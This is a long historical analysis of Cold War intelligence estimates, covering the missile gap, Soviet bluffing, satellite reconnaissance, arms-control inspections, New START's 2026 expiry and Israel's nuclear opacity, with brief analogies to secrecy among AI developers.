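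The campaign can't have caused the original error, since the 500 figure was almost three years old by then, but it did make the error harder to correct. Eisenhower's secrecy about how the United States watched the Soviet Union also made correction harder, and so helped keep Americans afraid of the Soviets. He had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the earlier bomber forecasts, and the answer made him skeptical of the new ones. He also knew about the U-2 flights but did not tell Congress, so senators who heard him deny the gap couldn't examine his reasons, and many concluded that his officials were foolish or dishonest.

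### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted Americans to overestimate his missile force. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. He also boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

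The bluff worked partly because earlier Soviet announcements had been true. The agencies noted in December 1957 that Moscow's claims about its missile tests had generally reflected real achievements. In 1959 CIA analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact in at least two papers, and the August 1960 estimate still dated production from early that year. Army intelligence disagreed and saw no evidence that the Soviets had made more ICBMs than their tests required.

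The American forecast had peaked more than a year before Khrushchev's announcement, so he didn't create it, but his boasts made it harder to abandon. They had this effect because the Soviet Union was closed, and American analysts had no photographs of the bases or the factories' output to check them against. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax, but the CIA didn't think his word alone settled the matter. An AI developer could use secrecy as Khrushchev did, by publishing one impressive result and hinting at many more.

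### Britain's lower estimates

In the same years, British intelligence estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately than the Americans did, using very similar and perhaps identical raw information. Soviet secrecy therefore can't fully explain the American error. It left a wide range of possible estimates, and the two countries' analysts chose different ones partly because they made different assumptions.

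For most of the period, the British did relatively poorly at estimating the medium- and intermediate-range missiles that could reach Western Europe, so they weren't better at estimating missiles in general. Analysts in both countries were also slow to revise their views. The comparison suggests only that bad information did not make the American ICBM figures inevitable.

The most damaging American assumption was probably that Moscow would want a large force as soon as it could build one. Agencies had relied on this assumption in the bomber forecasts and kept it after those forecasts proved wrong. It also explains why agencies with no stake in missile spending accepted a forecast many times too high. The Air Force's interest, the election and Khrushchev's boasts all pushed the figures up or kept them from falling, but each mattered less than this shared belief about Soviet aims.

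### What the scare changed in American missile programs

The United States would have built ICBMs without fear of a missile gap. Before the Gaither panel reported, the country planned to deploy 80 Atlas and Titan missiles, along with shorter-range ones, and was developing the Polaris missile for submarines. The first Atlas became operational in September 1959, only a few months before the first Soviet ICBM.

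The scare sped up some of this work and added to it. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs. But Sputnik might have had much of this effect even if the agencies had never forecast 500 missiles. SAC also dispersed its bombers and prepared to keep some in the air. According to Kaplan, it resisted putting bombers in hardened shelters because it preferred to spend the money on more planes.

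The growth of the American force after the gap had disappeared is harder to explain. Kennedy expanded the Polaris and Minuteman programs in early 1961, before the agencies made their final correction. But his administration planned for about 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and 41 Polaris submarines long after it knew how few missiles the Soviets had.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said in 1967 that the administration had been guarding against a possible Soviet build-up. He admitted that the United States would not have needed so large a force if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The political scientist Desmond Ball instead emphasizes bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and Congress. McNamara's explanation probably accounts for some of the increase, since the Soviets could still have built many more missiles. But it doesn't easily explain why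 the administration chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles rather than several hundred, and Ball's account fits that choice better. The missile gap probably made the American build-up faster and easier to fund, but correcting the estimate did little to reverse the build-up.

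## How often secrecy leads to overestimates

The missile gap suggests that a closed state looks stronger than it is, but famous errors may be a biased sample. An overestimate that frightens Congress leads to hearings and new weapons, and eventually people write books about the mistake. Historians have less reason to write about errors that nobody noticed.

Garthoff lists American errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s that never became public issues. American agencies overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers, all-weather fighters, the size of the armed forces late in the decade, and the nuclear stockpile at the start of the decade. They underestimated military spending, medium bombers, uranium production, and the size of the armed forces early in the decade. This is only one historian's list, but with five overestimates and four underestimates, it shows no strong tilt toward overestimation.

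Both errors about the armed forces came from an estimate that hardly changed. Soviet forces grew from under 4 million people in 1948 to nearly 6 million in 1952–53, then shrank to around 4 million by the late 1950s. American estimates stayed between 4 and 4.5 million through the early and middle 1950s, so they were too low at the peak and too high a few years later.

### The bomber gap

The bomber gap was a public scare about Soviet planes that could reach the United States. Garthoff writes that the agencies projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, while Kaplan puts the projection at 500. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus about 50 used as tankers. In 1954 the agencies also expected the Soviets to have 850 tankers by 1959 to refuel bombers on the way to America, but the Soviets acquired about 70.

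The agencies made the opposite mistake about medium bombers, which mainly threatened Europe and Asia. They expected the force to level off at about 700 planes by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. They repeated both mistakes with missiles. In February 1960 they forecast that the Soviets would have about 400 ICBM launchers and 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles in 1963, a total of 650. The Soviets actually had about 91 and 600, a total of 691.

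The Soviet Union was equally closed in both cases, so secrecy can't explain why one forecast was too high and the other too low. Wohlstetter blames American ethnocentrism. American analysts cared most about weapons that could hit America and assumed Moscow did too, although NATO had nuclear forces much closer to Soviet territory.

### Wohlstetter's 51 predictions

In 1974 Wohlstetter tested the common belief that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces. He went through the defense secretaries' annual Posture Statements to Congress from 1962 to 1972 and took every long-range prediction of Soviet strategic missile and bomber numbers that he could check by mid-1972. All 51 were newly declassified.

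Wohlstetter (1974) used these statements instead of intelligence estimates because the secretaries gave precise numbers and used them to justify weapons programs. The secretaries also said that their high figures exceeded the highest in the national estimates. Their statements were therefore a good place to look for any exaggeration of the threat. He left out short-range predictions that mainly covered launchers already under construction. *Rivals, but No "Race"* argues that longer-range predictions matter more for decisions about new weapons and leave more room for prejudice in either direction.

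Each prediction was a range. In February 1962, for example, Robert McNamara predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. By Wohlstetter's count they had 570, which was within the range but above its midpoint. The Soviet force exceeded the midpoint in 49 of the 51 cases and the high figure in 42, and it was never smaller than the low figure.

| Force | Predictions | Average midpoint, as a share of the actual force | Average high figure, as a share of the actual force |
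|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | 87% |

These averages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because each total included missiles that the Americans had already seen. Among missiles the Soviets had not started building at the time of the forecast, the actual increase in ICBMs averaged three times the midpoint prediction, and the increase in submarine missiles averaged twice the prediction.

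The Americans did much better with launchers already under construction. Their estimates of how many the Soviets would finish by a given date averaged 3% too low for ICBMs and 2% too high for submarine missiles. They could see what the Soviets were already building, and their large errors came from predicting what the Soviets would decide to build next.

Wohlstetter thinks the embarrassment of the missile gap pushed forecasters to the opposite extreme. They also assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles to destroy some American cities, an assumption the NIEs relied on too. In 1964, according to Garthoff, the NIEs forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970. Even the Air Force, which had inflated the missile gap, expected only 600 to 900, but the Soviets had 1,371.

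Still, the 51 predictions are weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be. Two defense secretaries made them about four forces over a single decade, often repeating the same assumption from one year to the next. One mistaken belief about Soviet aims could have produced most of the missile errors. In the count of 49, a small error about aging bombers also counts as much as a large one about new missiles.

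### What the 51 predictions leave out

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two arms-control advocates, replied that Wohlstetter had attacked a straw man, because analysts didn't believe that the United States always overestimated Soviet forces, and everyone knew that Sputnik had been a surprise. They also thought he had chosen a convenient measure, the number of missiles. The danger from a missile force also depends on its accuracy and on how many warheads each missile carries, and the Pentagon had expected the Soviets to improve both sooner than they did.

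They added that he had left out the overestimates that justified major American programs. In 1967 McNamara said the United States had to plan as if the Soviets would have missile defenses around their major cities by the early 1970s. This assumption helped justify putting several warheads on each American missile, but the Soviets built such defenses only around Moscow. McNamara also said that China might test a long-range missile by the end of 1967. According to Halperin and Stone, it did not do so until 1973. Fear of Chinese missiles helped justify an American missile defense.

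Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, recalled that the United States had once expected about 2,000 long-range Soviet interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no identifiable short-range ones. But Nitze thought the forecast had been reasonable, because the Soviets had tested a system against both aircraft and missiles. He believed they gave up on using it against missiles because the new American warheads would have overwhelmed it. If he was right, the forecast proved wrong partly because of how the United States responded to it.

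*The Track Record in Strategic Estimating* (Hewitt, Ashton and Milligan, 1976), an internal CIA review, found that the estimates of the late 1960s had been too low on ICBMs and too high on missile defenses. Wohlstetter's choice of years also affects his result, because he starts in 1962 and so leaves out the bomber gap and most of the missile gap. Later forecasts were often too high again. CIA's *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces* (1989) found that every annual estimate from 1974 through 1986 had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernize their forces. In 1975 the agencies expected the Soviets to replace more than 90% of their missiles and bombers within ten years, but they replaced less than 60%. The forecasts were too high partly because analysts had used the build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to what would come next.

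So Wohlstetter disproved the claim that American officials regularly overestimate a closed rival. His evidence does not show that they regularly underestimate one.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In October 1946, American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the forecast became more precise and less accurate over the next three years. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (July 1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

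The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. Five days earlier, analysts had repeated the forecast of a Soviet bomb in 1953. They repeated it in September, three days before Truman announced the test, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*.

American analysts were too confident that the Soviets lacked uranium. They based their figures for Soviet reserves on prewar geology and had no direct evidence of the deposits that Soviet miners were already working in the Urals. But they had a strong clue from a source at a chemical plant in eastern Germany, which was sending the Soviet Union about 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and 30 tons could have helped produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. At that monthly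 rate, the estimated Soviet reserves of 2,200 tons would have lasted about three years. The analysts trusted their estimate of the reserves and discounted the calcium.

In June 1947, American analysts wrote that if "in the worst case" the Soviets matched the American pace from then on, January 1950 was "the absolute lower limit" for a first Soviet bomb. The Soviets beat that limit by four months. The worst case was too mild because, as Steury points out, the American timeline left out the help the Soviets got from spies, captured German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb could work.

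A year after the test, underestimates had given way to overestimates. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs that it could use against the United States. Garthoff writes that the Soviet Union had no stockpile of ready weapons.

### Biological weapons and Iraq before 1991

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to develop vaccines and other civilian products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The program employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director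 of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

Yet in 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia. The biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. The government overstated the evidence for this supposed attack while knowing far too little about the real program.

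Iraq hid a large nuclear program behind a small one that inspectors could visit. International inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. After the war, inspectors found more than 20. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Few analysts had expected anyone to revive it.

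Politicians' warnings were closer to the truth in this case. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush said that people who measured Iraq's nuclear timetable in years might be seriously underestimating the threat. He was seeking support for a war, but the program was much larger than his intelligence agencies knew.

### Team B

By the mid-1970s, many officials worried that the CIA was complacent, because forecasts in the previous decade had underestimated the Soviet ICBM force. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let a group of outside critics, known as Team B, use its evidence to write their own assessment of Soviet aims. Team B concluded that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough military superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly.

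Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviets to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but they had 235. It predicted a mobile missile defense that the Soviets never deployed. It denied that economic limits were slowing the Soviet build-up, although Soviet leaders had just cut the growth of military spending.

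Team B's worst mistake was to treat missing evidence as ominous. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviets were developing a way to detect submarines without using sound. Finding nothing is normally a reason to be at least slightly less worried, as it was when the U-2 photographs showed no missile sites.

According to Garthoff, the official estimates of these years generally overstated the threat too, so Team B was choosing the higher end of a range that was already too high.

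### What predicts the direction of error

| What analysts estimated | Threat overestimated | Threat underestimated |
|---|---|---|
| Present stock | Soviet atomic bombs in 1950; Soviet troops in the late 1950s | Soviet troops in the early 1950s; Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 |
| Future deployment | Soviet heavy bombers; ICBMs before 1961; missile defenses | Soviet medium bombers; medium-range missiles; ICBMs after 1962 |
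| Date of a breakthrough | Chinese, North Korean and Iranian ICBMs | First Soviet atomic bomb |
| Purpose | Team B on Soviet war aims | Soviet missiles in Cuba; Biopreparat |

In these cases, what analysts were estimating doesn't predict whether they overestimated or underestimated. The Cuban entry is a September 1962 estimate in which the agencies concluded that Moscow probably would not put long-range missiles on the island, when it was already doing so. Sherman Kent, whose board drafted the estimate, later examined the mistake in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964).

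Halperin and Stone suggest that Americans were slow to believe the Soviets could make a breakthrough, then too quick to assume they could mass-produce the result, and finally surprised at how long production went on. This pattern fits the atomic bomb and the ICBM well, but it doesn't hold for all breakthroughs. The CIA's 1989 review covered 17 Soviet weapon systems that analysts had expected to enter service since 1970. The analysts' predicted dates were too early for ten systems, about right for six and too late for only one.

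Other countries' missiles also arrived later than some Americans feared. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that North Korea or Iran could fly an ICBM within about five years of deciding to build one, and suggested that both had already decided. Cirincione (2003), in *The Declining Ballistic Missile Threat*, noted five years later that neither had flown one. US intelligence agencies had estimated in 1993 and 1995 that no new country was likely to field an ICBM for 15 years. They were right, since North Korea did not test one until 2017. But the commission's view shaped official estimates in the meantime.

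The last big surprise seems to be a better guide than secrecy alone to whether analysts will overestimate or underestimate a rival. After missing the date of the first Soviet bomb, American analysts credited Moscow with bombs it didn't have. Sputnik helped produce the false belief in a missile gap, and embarrassment over that mistake helped produce the low forecasts of the 1960s, which in turn led to Team B. The discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991 made it easier to believe, wrongly, in 2003 that Iraq was hiding another. The pattern rests on only a handful of cases, and it can't explain the medium bombers.

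Secrecy makes both large overestimates and large underestimates possible, but high estimates have a political advantage because people fear being surprised. Joseph Alsop, the columnist who said he had coined the phrase "missile gap", still defended the fear in 1974. He said that about 30% of the intelligence community had believed in a gap in October 1960, and argued that doing nothing was therefore like taking a 30% chance of national destruction. But the share of analysts who believe something isn't the probability that it's true, and a real gap would not have made a Soviet attack certain. Halperin and Stone describe a less sincere way of promoting high estimates, in which officials reveal only the alarming parts of a secret estimate.

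The advantage isn't permanent. The low ICBM forecasts persisted for most of the 1960s, when many officials and experts expected Moscow to settle for a smaller force. The advantage is probably greatest just after a rival reveals something nobody expected. If an AI developer announced a breakthrough it had kept secret for a year, its competitors might then overestimate everything else it was hiding.

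## Satellite reconnaissance and arms-control data exchanges

Until 1960, American analysts forecast Soviet missile numbers without having seen most of the country. In August 1960 a satellite returned film of large areas no U-2 had reached, and in September 1961 American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. Over the next half century the two governments agreed not to block each other's satellites, then began declaring their weapons and letting inspectors check.

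### From the U-2 to Corona

The U-2 took sharp photographs, but each flight covered only part of the Soviet Union and could start a diplomatic crisis. According to Bird and Bird, Soviet protests and hopes for arms control led Eisenhower to stop the overflights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy.

President Eisenhower approved a satellite program, Corona, in February 1958. The fourteenth attempt was the first to return usable pictures. That satellite carried 20 pounds of film and photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The images were much less sharp than the U-2's, but the Soviets had no way to shoot the satellite down. The next successful mission, in December 1960, was the first to photograph an ICBM site, and by the following summer analysts had identified two more.

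Other sources helped explain why the satellites were finding so few. In October 1960 a new missile exploded at Tyuratam, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan, and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. But American analysts noticed that many aircraft flew to the range the next day and that testing stopped for three months. They gradually worked out that the Soviets had been testing a second-generation ICBM.

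A photograph of empty forest can't show whether a government has decided not to build missiles or is building them somewhere else. Evidence that the Soviets were working on a better missile made it easier to believe that they had decided to wait. Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet officer who called the missile gap a hoax, also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

### From the sites seen to the sites missed

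The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) sets out the agencies' new reasoning. The agencies knew what to look for because Soviet launch sites closely resembled the pads at the test range. They had found three ICBM complexes under construction and a possible fourth. At Yurya, the most advanced, the Soviets had been building eight launchers since autumn 1959 and would probably finish in early 1962. A fifth site, Plesetsk, seemed to be an older type that might have two, four or more launchers.

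The agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half the area where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. Many suspected places turned out to be empty, but two of the five sites were in places they had not suspected, so there could easily be others in the part they hadn't seen. The low figure of 10 launchers allowed for a few at the test range and at one complex, perhaps Plesetsk, while the high figure of 25 allowed for several complexes the cameras had missed.

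For mid-1963 the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers, using simple arithmetic:

- **High figure:** eight complexes were already under construction and the Soviets would start four more by the end of 1961. Twelve complexes of eight launchers, plus the existing 25, make 121.
- **Low figure:** six were under construction and two more would follow. Eight complexes of eight launchers, plus the existing 10, make 74.

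The declassified text doesn't explain why the agencies started from six and eight. But they had found three complexes, or four counting the possible one, in roughly half of the likely area, and doubling those numbers gives six and eight.

Construction time made the forecast much more reliable than earlier ones. If a complex took at least 18 months to build, any that the Soviets had not yet started could not be ready before spring 1963. The agencies also believed they would see the construction needed for any later increase of 100 or more launchers a year, so planners no longer had to prepare for hundreds of missiles appearing without warning.

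| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | No figure | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The joint estimate was still too high for 1961, but its forecast for 1963 was right. The agencies continued to believe that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable, the assumption that had misled them before, but they could now check how fast the Soviets were building.

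### The Air Force's dissent

The Air Force's intelligence chief had the same photographs but rejected the joint figures. The declassified text gives three of his four reasons: the Soviets were still test-firing their first ICBM, they could adapt the new type of launch pad to use it, and their "aggressive foreign policy" indicated that they had a substantial force. Since the missile had been ready for more than 18 months, he thought they had probably deployed about 50.

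The foreign-policy argument was the weakest, because Khrushchev's bluff depended on Americans reasoning in just this way. The Soviets could have adapted the pads, but the other agencies pointed out that they would have to redesign much of the equipment for handling and fueling the missile.

The photographs made it unlikely that there were 50 launchers but did not rule it out. If the older launchers also came in groups of eight, scattered at random, 50 would have filled about six complexes. If Plesetsk was one of these, cameras covering half the area would have missed the other five about 3% of the time. Twenty-five launchers would have filled about three complexes, and the cameras would have missed the other two 25% of the time. The Air Force suspected that complexes held more than eight launchers, which would support its case. With 16 in each, 50 launchers would also have filled about three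 complexes, and the chance of missing the other two would again have been 25%.

Even so, the new evidence led the Air Force to cut its figures for mid-1961 and mid-1963 to less than half of those it had given in June. The agencies still disagreed, but over a much smaller range.

The Navy dissented in the other direction. It thought the evidence as a whole pointed against ICBMs at Plesetsk. But Plesetsk was the only place where the Soviets had deployed their first ICBM, as analysts confirmed from satellite photographs in 1962. The Navy's low forecasts had been among the best, but it was still wrong about a blurred picture of a particular site.

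### The missiles facing Europe

The same evidence that lowered estimates of the ICBM threat confirmed a large threat to Europe. Analysts firmly identified about 50 medium-range missile sites, with around 200 launch pads, between the Baltic and southern Ukraine. They estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 of these launchers ready for use across the country, most within range of NATO targets. The June estimate was nearly the same, but the agencies were now much more confident. They also learned that the missiles, which they had believed were mobile, were at fixed sites.

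The agencies then expected the medium- and intermediate-range force to level off at 350 to 450 launchers, which again proved too low. They could not learn from photographs how many missiles Moscow would consider enough.

### Agreeing to be watched

Eisenhower had first tried to get this kind of information by agreement. At the Geneva summit in July 1955, he proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other take photographs from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the proposal, known as Open Skies, as a plan for espionage. The Soviets would have given up more than they gained, since they could already learn a good deal about American bases from newspapers and maps. They were also weaker than many Americans believed, and aerial photographs would have shown it. The U-2 began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in 1956.

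By the end of 1962 both the United States and the Soviet Union had reconnaissance satellites, so each had an interest in protecting them. In 1972 they signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which are the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check what another state has. Each also promised not to deliberately hide weapons in ways that would impede this checking. But neither had to change its normal construction practices, so each could keep building indoors whatever it usually built there.

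Verification by satellite influenced what the two sides chose to limit. They could use satellite images to count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile, just as images of a data center don't reveal what its chips are computing. SALT therefore limited launchers, and the number of warheads kept growing as both countries went on fitting several to each missile.

### How inspectors check a declaration

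Governments had to supply the figures that satellites couldn't. In the SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, the United States declared 2,283 strategic missile launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union declared 2,504. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side listed its missiles and their locations, and the other sent inspectors to check the lists and watch the missiles being destroyed. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

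START, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons and required both sides to share data from missile test flights. It usually counted warheads by assigning a fixed number to each type of missile. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and counted the warheads actually on each missile. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each bomber as one. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons. Each could conduct up to 18 inspections a year.

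Suppose the United States declared that a base had 150 Minuteman missiles carrying one warhead each. The missile was designed to carry up to three, and it looks the same from above however many it carries. Russian inspectors would fly in at short notice and name the base they wanted to visit, and the Americans then had to stop moving missiles there. When the inspectors arrived at the base, their escorts told them how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The Americans opened its nose and let them count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design. If the inspectors counted three instead of one, the declaration was false.

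If the United States had secretly put three warheads on 30 of the 150 missiles, one inspection would have had a 20% chance of finding the fraud. After ten, the yearly maximum for this type of inspection, the chance would have been 89% if the inspectors chose missiles at random and the Americans left the extra warheads in place. If only three missiles carried extra warheads, ten inspections would have found one about 18% of the time. Inspectors were therefore likely to catch large-scale cheating but to miss a few extra warheads, which mattered much less in arsenals of this size.

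Such a small sample is useful because inspectors can check it against the declaration, and one wrong count casts doubt on the whole list. Without a declaration, inspectors who found three warheads on a missile would learn about that missile and little else. Similarly, a single satellite photograph of a missile at an undeclared site would be evidence of a violation. However, declarations can't settle every dispute. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia displayed what it said was the missile's launch canister and denied that the missile could fly far enough to be banned.

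### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, but much of the openness it required had already ended. The two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. In the last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States declared 1,420. The treaty's expiration ended the legal limits on both arsenals and the two countries' renewed promise not to interfere with each other's satellites.

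Shortly after New START expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed a reported informal deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and six months later the United States and Russia were not holding talks. In late September, the Kremlin was still calling for negotiations to begin, DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

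The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is smaller. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the other two.

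Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, so neither side knows as little as it did in 1957. The new uncertainty is mostly about warheads. A base with 150 missiles that can each carry up to three warheads might now hold anywhere from 150 to 450, and loading more takes far less time than digging a silo. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, already treats this as a threat. Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*, reports him saying in July that Washington had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity quickly. Gatilov also said that the United States was not yet talking about directly increasing its warheads, so he was describing only what it could do.

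### Do reconnaissance satellites prevent attacks?

The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether countries with reconnaissance satellites are safer. They compared new data on which countries had such satellites with records of military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. According to their summary for the Lowy Institute, other countries were less likely to attack satellite owners in major disputes. The result held when they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

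Their explanation is that satellites make surprise difficult. Most spying stops working once the target knows about it, because the target can remove the spy or fix the leak. But an army that knows a satellite is overhead still can't easily hide its tanks. A would-be attacker therefore expects its victim to see its preparations, and the satellite's owner has less reason to strike first out of fear of an attack.

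The study covers many years but relatively few satellite owners. The first three were the United States, the Soviet Union and China. All three had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the effect of their satellites from everything else that made attacking them dangerous. The finding also concerns attacks rather than arms races, and a country that no longer fears a surprise attack may still want more missiles than its rival.

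Russia's war in Ukraine shows that an attacker may go ahead even when it knows its preparations are visible. Early and Gartzke argued in Good Authority that Russia could not hide a larger invasion as it had disguised its troops in 2014. Satellite images revealed the build-up before February 2022, but Russia invaded anyway. Gartzke and Early later pointed out that knowing where Russia was preparing to strike helped Ukraine defend itself. The invasion doesn't contradict their statistical result, since Ukraine depended heavily on other countries' satellites.

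### Did forces shrink once the facts were known?

American and Soviet missile arsenals grew in the 1960s. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs by 1967, six years after the intelligence estimate that ended belief in a missile gap. The Soviet Union went from 91 launchers in mid-1963 to 1,371 in mid-1970, and for most of that time it had its own satellites observing the American build-up. Worldwide, nuclear stockpiles did not peak until about 1986, at roughly 70,000 warheads.

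Correcting the American estimate may have added to the danger at first. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear forces. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and he had few missiles that could reach America. Many historians think this was one of his reasons for sending medium-range missiles to Cuba the following year, although he also wanted to protect the island from invasion.

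The large cuts came later. In 1990 each side had just over 10,000 strategic warheads under START's counting rules, and by 2018 both had met New START's limit of 1,550. Inspections made these cuts easier to accept, because neither side had to trust the other's word. But the end of the Cold War probably mattered more. In autumn 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections.

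Better observation can also alert a rival to a build-up. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite photographs found that China was building about 300 missile silos in its northern deserts. They could count the silos but couldn't tell how many would hold missiles, and no treaty required China to disclose this. The photographs supported American officials' earlier concerns about Chinese secrecy.

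## Opacity: Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons

China didn't announce its new silos, but it acknowledges having nuclear weapons. Israel has never acknowledged having any and refuses to say whether it does. Outside researchers usually estimate that it has about 90 warheads. The policy was still in place in June 2026, when Modern Diplomacy's *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) urged a move to selective disclosure. Supporters of the policy think it prevented a nuclear arms race in the Middle East, while some critics think it encouraged one.

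### What opacity is

Opacity is a lasting policy of neither confirming nor denying a capability that others widely believe exists. Cohen (2009), in *Nuclear Legislation for Israel*, writes that no other Israeli security policy has as much public support. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, calls the policy a "diplomatic fiction" because governments around the world assume that Israel has nuclear weapons.

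| Policy | What the state has | What rivals believe | What the state says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A capability | That it has none, or they don't know | Nothing, or a cover story |
| Bluff | Little or nothing | That it has a lot | Boasts and hints |
| Opacity | A capability | That it has one | Neither yes nor no |
| Declared deterrence | A capability | That it has one | Yes |

Opacity differs from secrecy in that other states know the weapons exist, even though their owner does not acknowledge them. Rivals can plan against an opaque arsenal almost as well as against a declared one, although they may know less about its size. Israel kept its nuclear program secret for about a decade before it shifted to opacity.

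### The hidden plant at Dimona

In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked Shimon Peres, a 32-year-old defense official, to find a way to build a nuclear program that could produce weapons. France agreed in 1957 to help build a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev Desert, and Norway later sold Israel heavy water for it. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, trace the American discovery to the summer of 1960, when an American businessman mentioned the reactor to diplomats in Tel Aviv. By then it had been under construction for about two years. That September, the US ambassador's party flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what it was. An Israeli Treasury official improvised and told them it was a textile plant.

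In December the American intelligence agencies concluded that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose" of the site. Ben-Gurion told parliament two weeks later that it was a research reactor.

A chemical plant must separate the plutonium from reactor fuel before it can be used in a bomb. The French had designed an underground plant for Dimona, six stories deep. On December 2, 1960, an American intelligence committee reported that the project included such a plant. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) says that no other known American report got this right for most of the decade. Later analysts assumed that Israel would first have to decide to build a separation plant, and that they would probably notice if it did. It is still unknown why they lost the earlier finding.

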